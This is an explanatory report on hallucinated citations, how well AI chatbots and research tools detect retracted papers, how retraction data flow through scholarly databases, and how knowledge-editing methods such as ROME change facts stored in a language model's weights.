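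Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Their data stopped in August, so they assumed the trend continued to the end of the year. They call the figure conservative, partly because they counted only titles that don't exist and ignored real titles with the wrong authors.

Zhao and colleagues also missed the phantom references that have spread furthest, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited it. "Education Governance and Datafication", with 43 citations, would probably have passed this test.

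Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s reporters and the company Grounded AI used software to screen more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. The reporters then took the 100 that the software rated most suspicious and looked for the doubtful references through their links, on the web and in the cited journals' archives. They confirmed that 65 of the 100 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. Another 22 had genuine references, which shows how often software alone can be wrong, and 13 remained unclear.

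In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. Their software flagged cited titles with no close match in a database, and they then checked each one against the original PDF and the web.

| Audit | Publications | Share with at least one non-existent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% |
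| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections, to August 2025 | Up 2 to 23 percentage points |

The *Lancet* figure is far lower than the others. Part of the gap may come from the subjects covered, since computer scientists use chatbots heavily. But Zhao and colleagues found a rise about nine times the *Lancet* rate even in their least affected collection, and the rate was also high among the papers that people examined by hand for the *Nature* check. According to a reader's comment on the Retraction Watch article, the *Lancet* team excluded references without a working identifier, which may include many of the fakes. The *Lancet* count is probably much too low, although its rise since 2023 agrees with the other audits.

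### What journals catch and what they repair

Journals seem to miss most hallucinated references in the manuscripts they publish. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The true figure may be a little lower, because some unmatched references could be real works missing from the databases, which a journal would have no reason to remove. Moderators at arXiv reject a disproportionate number of manuscripts with hallucinated references, but the researchers estimate that 78.8% of these references still get through.

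Publishers rarely correct or retract these papers. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the 2,810 papers, so at most 56 had received a correction, retraction or other notice. Some of the papers were only weeks old, which makes the figure look slightly worse than it is, but the yearly rates suggest that most were from earlier years.

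Editors disagree about how journals should respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fake references, and thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones. Such cases make up 91% of the papers the team found, but in one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fake.

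Topaz's distinction makes sense for judging a paper's findings, but a fabricated reference that is incidental to one paper can still do harm if another author copies it into an argument that depends on it. Review articles are a particular concern because their rate of fabricated references was 57% higher than that of other papers.

Asking an author for a new reference list doesn't always fix fabricated references. A librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery didn't exist. The author sent Retraction Watch a replacement list that included more non-existent works, then a second list with real references. Editors can also cite works that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* quotes two scholars who disowned papers that the editorial had attributed to them.

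### When models write from other models' articles

Phantom references are easy to count because a work either exists or doesn't. A false claim that AI introduces in ordinary prose is harder to trace, particularly after other systems have rewritten it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) used a simulation to study how a false detail survives when models write from earlier models' articles. Chatbots can also repeat findings from retracted papers.

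Liu chose 12 facts and changed one detail of each. For example, NASA held a 2015 briefing about Mars in Washington, and the false version put it in Houston. Four models each wrote short articles for a general audience from a packet of 12 items. Six items gave the false version, two gave the correct one, two were background, and the last two depended on the experiment.

Two writers using the same model each wrote one article per round. After two shared rounds, the experiment split into two branches. In one branch, each packet ended with the two articles from the previous round, while in the other, outside material matched for length replaced them. The main comparison came in the fifth round, with 96 articles in each branch.

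| Articles in the fifth round (of 96) | Outside material | Earlier articles | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Stated it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |

When models wrote from earlier articles, the false claim appeared more often, but fewer articles presented it as true. One article said that most community posts put the briefing in Houston, while others put it in Washington. A fact-checker might approve this because it reports the posts accurately and doesn't take a side, but the next writer can still pick up "Houston" from it. In the migraine example, "some reports describe a 40% reduction" would preserve the number just as well as a confident sentence.

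Caution can even help a false claim survive. A writer who had to choose between Houston and Washington might leave Houston out, but one who reports the disagreement has to mention both.

Liu then tested whether editing the earlier articles would help. The edits replaced the false detail with something vague, so that "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Across the 12 facts, this made almost no difference while other copies of the error remained. In the first set of new articles, 35 of 48 repeated the false claim without rejecting it when the detail was present, compared with 36 of 48 when it was gone. In the second set, both counts were 36. One article written after the edit still said that most posts put the event in Houston, because other items in the writer's packet said so.

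The two headline results are less certain than they appear. Only the rise in complete false claims is statistically clear, because the interval for the fall in endorsement includes zero. One model, Kimi, accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. The others had little room for an increase, since at least 22 of their 24 articles already included it. Language models also did most of the scoring. A second model counted fewer false claims but found the same direction of change.

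The simulation was also unusually favourable to errors. False items outnumbered correct ones by three to one in the continuing supply, nobody told the models to check anything, and none of the correct items included a notice that the false version had been withdrawn. Because the supply of false items never stopped, the experiment can't show whether the models would have kept repeating the errors from their own articles after the original source had gone.

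## Tests of AI systems on retracted work, and retraction signals in search

The documents in Liu's simulation included no notice that the Houston version was wrong, but a retracted paper has one on the publisher's website and usually in several databases. An AI system could learn of the retraction in training or look it up when somebody asks a question. Researchers have tested both, with mostly poor results.

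### Answers from memory

For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. In September 2024 the team gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search. They asked it 30 times to rate each paper's quality on the one-to-four-star scale that the UK uses to assess university research.

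None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. About 73% of the papers received average scores between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four stars ("world leading"). Outdated training data explains little of this, because only eight of the papers first drew serious criticism after the model's training cutoff.

Two papers got into the test by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the researchers later excluded them. The model gave these papers an average of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so it could evidently mark a paper down when the notice was in the text it was given.

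The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The model called the claim true, partly true or supported by research in about two thirds of its answers, and false in only 1%. One of the endorsed claims was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. Its only fossil is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. Most of the other claims are harder to judge, since a retracted finding can still be true. The model's answers about public health were more cautious, and it consistently cast doubt on three claims about Covid-19.

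Asking about quality is an indirect test, because a model might have information about a retraction and leave it out. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) asked three models directly whether 161 of the same papers had been retracted. All 161 had been retracted before October 2023. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them offline, and all three had training data from at least nine months after the last retraction.

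| Model | Retracted papers it recognised (of 161) | Called "not retracted" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 88% |

These were famous cases, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary ones. They had still learned something, because all three recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guessing would have produced an overlap of less than one. But when they gave detailed reasons for a retraction, the reasons were usually wrong.

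Many of the "not retracted" answers said only that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. This suggests that the models were checking the text they were given and not using what they had learned in training. A differently worded question might have led them to use more of that knowledge.

When Thelwall gave the models the full text of 34,070 unretracted papers from the publisher MDPI, they rarely called one retracted. They did so 55 times in roughly 49,000 usable answers, an error rate of 0.11%. This rate excludes the nearly half of all answers that were missing or in the wrong format.

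Retractions are also rare, so even this low rate is a problem. Suppose journals have retracted ten papers out of 10,000. The best model would catch about two of the ten. At the overall false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 11 sound papers, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Readers couldn't use the details to tell true warnings from false ones, because some false alarms came with a complete but invented retraction notice. In one, a model accused a real paper of plagiarism and cited COPE's guidelines.

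The models can't make up for this by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked whether the MDPI papers had clear errors in their methods, all three models answered yes for most of them. Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal.

Gaps in the training data may explain part of the poor recall. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contained about 48% of the retracted health and biology papers that the researchers looked for. In a sample of 145 of these papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. A model trained only on peS2o would therefore have no information about many of the retractions. Developers also train models on web pages, which are more likely to cover famous retractions like those in Thelwall's test.

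### Chatbots and research tools that can search

In April 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 references and asked them to identify the retracted ones. The list included 50 retracted papers by the anaesthesia researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that were still in good standing, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch reported the results in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

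On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The gap suggests that the chatbots relied partly on the author's reputation instead of looking up each paper. At these rates, a chatbot would flag fewer than 25 retracted papers and about ten unretracted ones.

In July the researchers repeated the test on seven of the chatbots. This time some answers hedged, for instance by calling a paper "worth double-checking". Metze considered that useless in practice, since people wanted the chatbot to do the checking.

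Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. For each paper, they asked the models which study had reached its conclusion, so a correct answer would name the retracted paper and mention the retraction. GPT-4o used the retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in just over 60% of them. Grok 3 used them in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half. DeepSeek-V3 found only one of the papers and invented references in 82 answers.

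GPT-4o did far better here than the smaller version did in Thelwall's quality test. The type of question probably explains much of the difference, because the model had to look for one particular paper, whose record may include the retraction.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, imitated a researcher starting a new topic. Between June and September 2025, they tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, ten of them heavily cited and five retracted very recently. They asked the tools for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted paper. Then they asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why.

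| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers cited without a warning in overviews (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are made for research, but none got all five answers right for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these tools rely on their own databases, which their makers don't update often enough to catch recent retractions. A general chatbot that searches the web can find the publisher's page or a news story.

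The overview column overstates how well some tools did, because a tool that failed to find the retracted paper also avoided citing it. But the scoring was also strict, counting an answer as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the general chatbots, whose scores were only a few papers apart.

The clearest evidence that better data helps is a test described in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). In June 2025, reporters asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, other data providers, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. When tested on the same papers in August,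 it cited only five. The result may not generalise to other papers, but a drop from 18 to five is unlikely to be due to chance.

All the AI systems in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and results about language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, including the tendency to invent references. Failures to detect retractions may also be fading.

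AI systems still sometimes recommend retracted papers. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. Its top recommendation was a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on an immune-system molecule, it recommended one retracted in 2024 for falsified data. They don't name the version of ChatGPT, and two examples can't show how often this happens. But both requests asked for trustworthy work, which should have prompted a check for retractions.

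### From the journal to the database

News of a retraction can get lost between the journal's notice and a chatbot's answer, and the first place this can happen is at the publisher. The publisher normally creates the retraction signal by registering the notice with Crossref, the main agency for scholarly DOIs, in a record that points to the retracted paper's DOI. If the publisher only changes its own web page, or registers the retraction as a correction, software may never detect the retraction.

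Less formal warnings are even easier to miss. A reply under Retraction Watch's article on the Asemi trials says that Springer Nature and Thieme posted many editors' notes on the papers' web pages, but that databases didn't index them.

The Retraction Watch Database is a second route. Its staff look for notices and enter them by hand, so it can include retractions that publishers never registered properly. It can also cover papers that are no longer public, such as those in the "dark archive" where the computing society ACM keeps removed articles, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026). Each entry is classified as a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a reinstatement, with reasons chosen from a list of 111. Crossref acquired the database in 2023 and makes it freely available. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that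 it isn't comprehensive, because accurate entries take manual work and nobody has the resources to find everything.

NISO wrote its recommended practice to make publishers' own data more reliable. According to Retraction Watch's *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024), a group of 26 people from publishers, libraries, database companies and other organisations worked on it for two years. Science Editor reports that the draft drew more than 120 comments from 35 organisations. The final version came out in June 2024.

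NISO's practice covers how publishers create the data about a retraction, how those data pass between organisations and how websites display them. It applies to the records of both the retracted paper and the notice. Both records matter because someone who searches for the migraine trial by title will find the paper's record and may never open the notice. The practice also standardises expressions of concern, which tools often ignore. It doesn't cover which papers editors should retract, and publishers don't have to follow it.

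Retraction signals are also lost in the bibliographic databases that copy these records. Bakker and Riegelman (2018), in *Retracted Publications in Mental Health Literature*, looked up 144 retracted papers on several platforms and found 812 records. Forty per cent of the records gave no sign of the retraction. Only ten of the papers were marked as retracted everywhere they appeared, so whether readers saw a warning depended heavily on where they searched.

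Databases can also introduce errors when they copy retraction data. OpenAlex, a free catalogue that many research tools use, has a single yes-or-no field for whether a paper has been retracted. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) reports that the catalogue received accurate information from Crossref but misclassified papers when it reduced the different types of notice to that one field. The errors affected data from December 2023 to March 2024 and spread to any tool that copied it.

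OpenAlex now seems much better at marking retractions. Of the 397 retracted papers that *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found in the catalogue, it marked 392 (99%) as retracted. The sample included only papers retracted at least two years earlier, so the figure doesn't show how quickly OpenAlex marks new retractions. But it does suggest that missing labels in the main free catalogue are no longer a good excuse for citing an old retracted paper.

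Reference software depends on the same data. Another reader commented on Retraction Watch about downloading the records of 47 retracted papers from a single journal. The records were clearly marked when downloaded one at a time. In a bulk download from the Web of Science, only the "article type" field marked the papers as retracted, and the reader's reference program, EndNote, didn't show its usual alert, apparently because it didn't check that field.

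### From the database to the answer

Tools differ in how they handle retraction signals. In 2025 Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted and was still adding other sources. The Allen Institute for AI said its tool, Ai2 ScholarQA, didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said only that it doesn't claim to be completely accurate. According to Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers from their results.

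Tay, the librarian who investigated the phantom paper on datafication, tested several tools on two retracted papers from 2020. One was famous and had drawn a lot of published criticism. The other had received only a Retraction Watch post and one comment on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss papers.

- Ai2 ScholarQA described the famous paper's retraction but summarised the obscure one as if it were sound. Tay suspects that it relied on other papers that discussed the retraction, which the obscure paper didn't have.
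- Undermind did the opposite. Its record of the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, while its record of the famous one didn't.
- OpenAI's and Gemini's "deep research" modes, which search the open web, caught both.

NISO's advice to put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title looks sensible because the title stays with the record, and a language model will read it even if the tool's programmers wrote no code to handle retractions. Thelwall's second study also supports this advice. Its set of supposedly unretracted papers accidentally included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the three models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers.

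A tool can also have the right label in its database but leave it out of its answer. Scite's search page marked the famous paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without a warning. Retrieval tools often give the model only the passages that best match the question and a few details such as the title and authors. If the label is elsewhere in the record, the model doesn't receive it.

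Sometimes the model receives the retraction label and still doesn't mention it. Tay uploaded a PDF of a retracted paper, with "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across its pages, to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM. All three summarised the paper without a warning, and they often detected the stamp only when Tay asked whether the paper was retracted. A warning therefore shouldn't depend on the model to pass it on. Tay recommends that ordinary software add the label to each citation, and that tools look up the DOI of any PDF a user uploads, since a copy saved before the retraction has no stamp.

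Tay would have tools exclude retracted papers by default. That is the safest choice for someone asking a general question about migraine, but it works less well for someone who has heard the 40% figure and asks whether a hospital trial found it. If the tool has silently excluded the trial, that person can't learn of the retraction from it and may get only the answer that it found no such study. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that general chatbots should instead include retracted papers and clearly label them, because people may have historical or methodological reasons to ask about them. A tool could exclude retracted papers as evidence but still identify them as retracted when somebody asks about them.

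### What the label doesn't cover

Even if every tool handled retracted papers perfectly, the retraction label would apply only to the retracted paper, not to works that cite it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that 53% of the retracted papers in its sample had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 such citations confirmed by reading, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. OpenAlex can mark the retracted papers correctly and still supply those 15 citing works to a chatbot as sound evidence. The 24 citations are individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate a general rate.

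A proposed score for AI research tools misses the same kind of error. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) suggests taking all the works a tool cites as support and subtracting from one the fraction that are retracted and cited without a warning. A tool that cites ten works as support, one of them retracted and without a warning, would score 0.9. The score is easy to calculate from existing data, and it doesn't fall when a tool discusses a retraction openly. But in the migraine example, a chatbot that took the 40% from the encyclopedia article would get a perfect 1. It would outscore a chatbot that cited the retracted trial directly, even though its readers would find the error harder to spot.

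A tool could try to extend the warning by flagging every work that cites a retracted paper, and software already exists to find papers that cite a lot of retracted work. But as we saw with the faulty chemistry script, this would produce many false alarms. Cochrane's checks avoid them but require people to work on each review.

Retraction databases record only publishers' decisions, so they can't flag phantom references or a false sentence that a chatbot wrote and a website copied.

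### How lawyers check a case

American lawyers face a similar problem, because a court can overrule a decision that hundreds of documents cite. To check for this, they use citators, services that track how later courts have treated each case. The two best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. When a lawyer opens a case in one of these databases, a coloured warning symbol appears beside its name if a later court has overruled or criticised it.

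In 1873 Frank Shepard began selling lists of later citations to court cases, printed on gummed paper, which lawyers cut up and stuck next to the cases in their own books. This put any warning about a case in the copy the lawyer used, whereas a retraction notice on a journal's website doesn't appear on a PDF that a reader has already saved.

Lawyers also have a stronger reason to check, because if they rely on an overruled case, the other side's lawyers will probably notice and tell the judge. An author who cites a retracted paper seldom has an opponent who would gain from pointing it out.

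Citators still make a lot of mistakes. *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (Hellyer, 2018) examined 357 instances in which at least one of three citators reported that a later case treated an earlier one negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of them, and Bloomberg Law's BCite more than two thirds. The true error rates may be higher, because the sample left out any negative treatment that all three missed.

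Retractions ought to be easier to track than court decisions that later rulings undermine. A court may undermine an earlier decision without saying so plainly, so somebody has to read and interpret the new ruling. A retraction is a formal announcement about one named paper, so software only has to match it to the right record. OpenAlex marks 99% of old retractions, which suggests that this matching is achievable.

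However, law is ahead of science in tracking indirect citations. Since 2018, KeyCite has also put warnings on some cases that no court has criticised but that rely on an overruled decision. An equivalent for science would put a warning on the migraine review as soon as the journal retracted the hospital's trial. It would have to follow the citations one step further to put a warning on the encyclopedia article.

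## Editing a fact in a model's weights

A search tool that discards retracted papers doesn't help when a chatbot answers from its weights. To remove the 40% migraine figure, the developer has to change those weights. Knowledge editing changes one chosen fact by making a small, calculated change to the weights, without retraining the model.

### Where a model stores a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to locate a fact inside a model. The researchers gave the model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then scrambled the model's internal representation of "Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong, and restored the original activity at a single point each time to see which points brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, some of the most important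 points were in the model's middle layers, when it processed the last piece of the subject's name.

Part of each layer works like a lookup table. It multiplies a key, a list of numbers that represents the subject, by the layer's weights. The result is a value, another list of numbers, which represents what the model has learned about the subject. The same weights produce the values for every subject.

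Meng and colleagues used this picture to build an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It has three steps:

1. Find the key. The program runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averages the layer's activity at the last piece of the name.
2. Find the new value. The program searches for a list of numbers that, in place of the layer's normal output, makes the model most likely to give the new answer.
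3. Change the weights so that the key returns the new value, while the values for other keys change as little as possible.

### The rank-one update

The third step has an exact solution:

new *W* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

- *W* is the grid of weights in the layer.
- *k* is the subject's key, and *Wk* is the value it returns now.
- *v* is the new value, so *v* − *Wk* is the gap that the edit has to close.
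- *C* summarises the other keys in the layer. If *K* is a grid with those keys as its columns, *C* is *KK*ᵀ. Nobody has a full list of the keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*. It steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The change multiplies one column of numbers by one row. Mathematicians call such a grid "rank one", which gives the method its name.

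In a small example, each key has two numbers and each value is one percentage. The weights are (20, 20) and the migraine extract's key is (1, 1), so the layer returns 20 × 1 + 20 × 1 = 40. The journal corrects the figure to 35. The layer also stores five other subjects, four with the key (1, 0) and one with the key (0, 1), and all five should still return 20.

Four keys use the first direction and one uses the second, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), and the divisor is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The gap is −5, so *Λ* is −5 ÷ 1.25 = −4. The change is −4 × (0.25, 1), or (−1, −4).

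| | Before | Equal change to both weights | ROME's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20, 20 | 17.5, 17.5 | 19, 16 |
| Migraine extract | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Each of the four subjects | 20 | 17.5 | 19 |
| The fifth subject | 20 | 17.5 | 16 |
| Total squared disturbance | | 31.25 | 20 |

Both edits give the extract the right figure, but ROME's does less total damage because most of its change affects only one other subject. That subject is changed more so that the others are changed less, and no edit in this example could have left all five other subjects unchanged. Keys in real models have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to avoid collisions.

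Two later methods extend ROME. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which makes thousands of edits in one calculation and spreads them over several layers. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the new and old facts together, whereas ROME forces each key to return exactly its new value. After 10,000 edits, the model GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, against 21.0% with ROME applied one fact at a time. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the change to directions that the keys of 100,000 sampled Wikipedia facts barely use, so that those facts should keep their values. The tiny example has no such direction, because the other subjects' keys use both directions.

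### What the usual test gave away

These methods score close to perfect on the usual tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rescored them under conditions closer to ordinary use. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, ROME's score with the small chat model Llama 2 7B fell from 0.964 to 0.741. The score of MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes, fell from 0.967 to 0.288.

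The usual test feeds the model the right answer while it is answering. One question in the study asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If an edited model starts with the wrong first name, the testing program replaces it with "Horacio" before the model generates the next word, so the model could still earn partial credit for "Coppola". The program also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, so any nonsense after that doesn't count.

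Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions and changed the test conditions separately. Their results, put in order, show how ROME's score fell.

| Conditions (each row adds one change) | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| The usual test | 0.985 |
| Instructions precede the question | 0.930 |
| The model continues from its own words | 0.851 |
| An AI judge marks the whole answer right or wrong | 0.783 |
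| The model decides when to stop | 0.556 |

Scores fell most when the model was allowed to finish its answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the expected "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel, then kept repeating the name. A reader could still learn the right name from the second answer, so part of the drop reflects bad writing rather than a failed correction.

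### Facts linked to the edited one

Correcting one fact often requires changing others. If a footballer moves to a club abroad, the player's league should change too, but not their nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how five editing methods affected such linked facts in GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the linked facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

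If anything, the second figure understates the disruption. A fact counts as disturbed only if GPT-J got it right before the edit, but the percentage is out of all the facts that should have stayed the same. Among the facts that GPT-J got right before the edit, the share disturbed must be at least as high.

These results look much worse than the original ones. Meng and colleagues reported that after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL still favoured the right answer for 75% of neighbouring facts, compared with 78% before. But those facts were about other subjects. If an edit moved the Space Needle to Paris, for example, they would check whether the model still placed other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The ripple test includes other facts about the same subject, and the model uses the subject's key to help recall all of them. An edit that redirects the key to change the footballer's club can therefore easily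 change the nationality as well.

This may also explain why AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts of the five methods (71%), although Fang and colleagues designed it to protect existing knowledge. It can protect the sampled keys but not the key it has to redirect.

An edit can also damage facts about unrelated subjects, because keys overlap. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) note in *SUIT* that the key for the browser Chrome includes features that many other names share, such as being a proper noun. They removed the shared part of the key before editing and narrowed the change in value, which preserved other facts much better than AlphaEdit did. Huang and colleagues reduced ripple damage by planning the new values for linked facts together and refusing edits that looked too risky. A dependency record still has to supply the list of linked facts.

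An edit can also produce new falsehoods. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model made up a claim to fit the edit, that he had invented the first vaccine. They warn that even a successful edit can lead to guesses like this.

### Thousands of edits

Removing every retracted finding from a model would take tens of thousands of edits. New retractions keep arriving, so the edits couldn't all be made in one batch. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then asked the edited questions under realistic conditions. With the ROME editing method, about one in 1,000 answers was correct.

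AlphaEdit lasts longer. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the method's published results at 2,000 edits and then tested it with more. The study counted an edit as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Successful edits (%) | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
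| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

By 5,000 edits, all four models were choosing between the old and new answers with about chance accuracy. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether GPT-J's strange recovery is real or a quirk of the test. The edits also weakened other abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge exam fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and the model got worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, perhaps because their layers are designed differently.

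Whether edits are made all at once or one after another seems to matter more than how many there are. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single batch of 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B worked well, but that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 successive edits. The paper attributes this to successive edits pushing the weights further and further from where they started. The worst-case distance grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, but only with the logarithm of that number if each edit takes the earlier ones into account.

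One proposed update keeps a running summary of all the keys edited so far. After each edit, the weights match those that a single batch of all the edits would have produced, apart from rounding errors, and the worst-case distance stops growing.

Other 2026 methods also keep working after many edits. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts and reports that the model still answers well about both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several durable methods share a step that normalises each update, and that performance collapses immediately without it. With the step in place, early edits made later ones more stable. The collapse therefore seems to result from particular methods rather than from editing in general.

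Edits that last can still fail when a model has to reason from them. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, tested Llama 3.1 8B after a long series of edits. AlphaEdit scored 0.912 when the test fed in the right answer and 0.604 when it didn't. On questions that required combining an edited fact with other reasoning steps, it scored 0.079. Their own method, which rehearses old edits and also trains the model on unrelated examples of good answers, raised the reasoning score to 0.184, so more than four in five answers were still wrong.

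### When there is no new answer

To search for a new value, ROME needs a target word or phrase for the model to produce. The developer could enter "Apple" if Apple bought Chrome from Google, or "35%" if a journal corrected a figure from 40%. A retraction often provides no replacement to enter. The retracted migraine trial no longer supports the 40% figure, but the retraction doesn't show that the extract is useless, so entering "0%" would replace one unsupported claim with another.

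Logicians distinguish revision, which replaces a belief, from contraction, which drops a belief without asserting its opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) traces this distinction to work published in 1985. Most retractions call for contraction. Doyle's truth maintenance program could drop a belief by deleting a reason for it, but a layer's weights don't store reasons that can be deleted.

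A developer might instead edit in a denial, such as "the extract does not cut migraines by 40%". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that this can lead a model to assert the claim the edit denies. One of their examples concerns Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue was French. After an edit saying it was English, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed on negated questions like this. When the researchers instead edited in that her mother tongue was *not* English, the models still tended to answer "English".

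Liu and colleagues think the edit mainly ties the name to the word, and that using "is" or "is not" makes little difference. If so, editing in a denial of the 40% figure could make a model more likely to produce that figure, much like the backfire effect.

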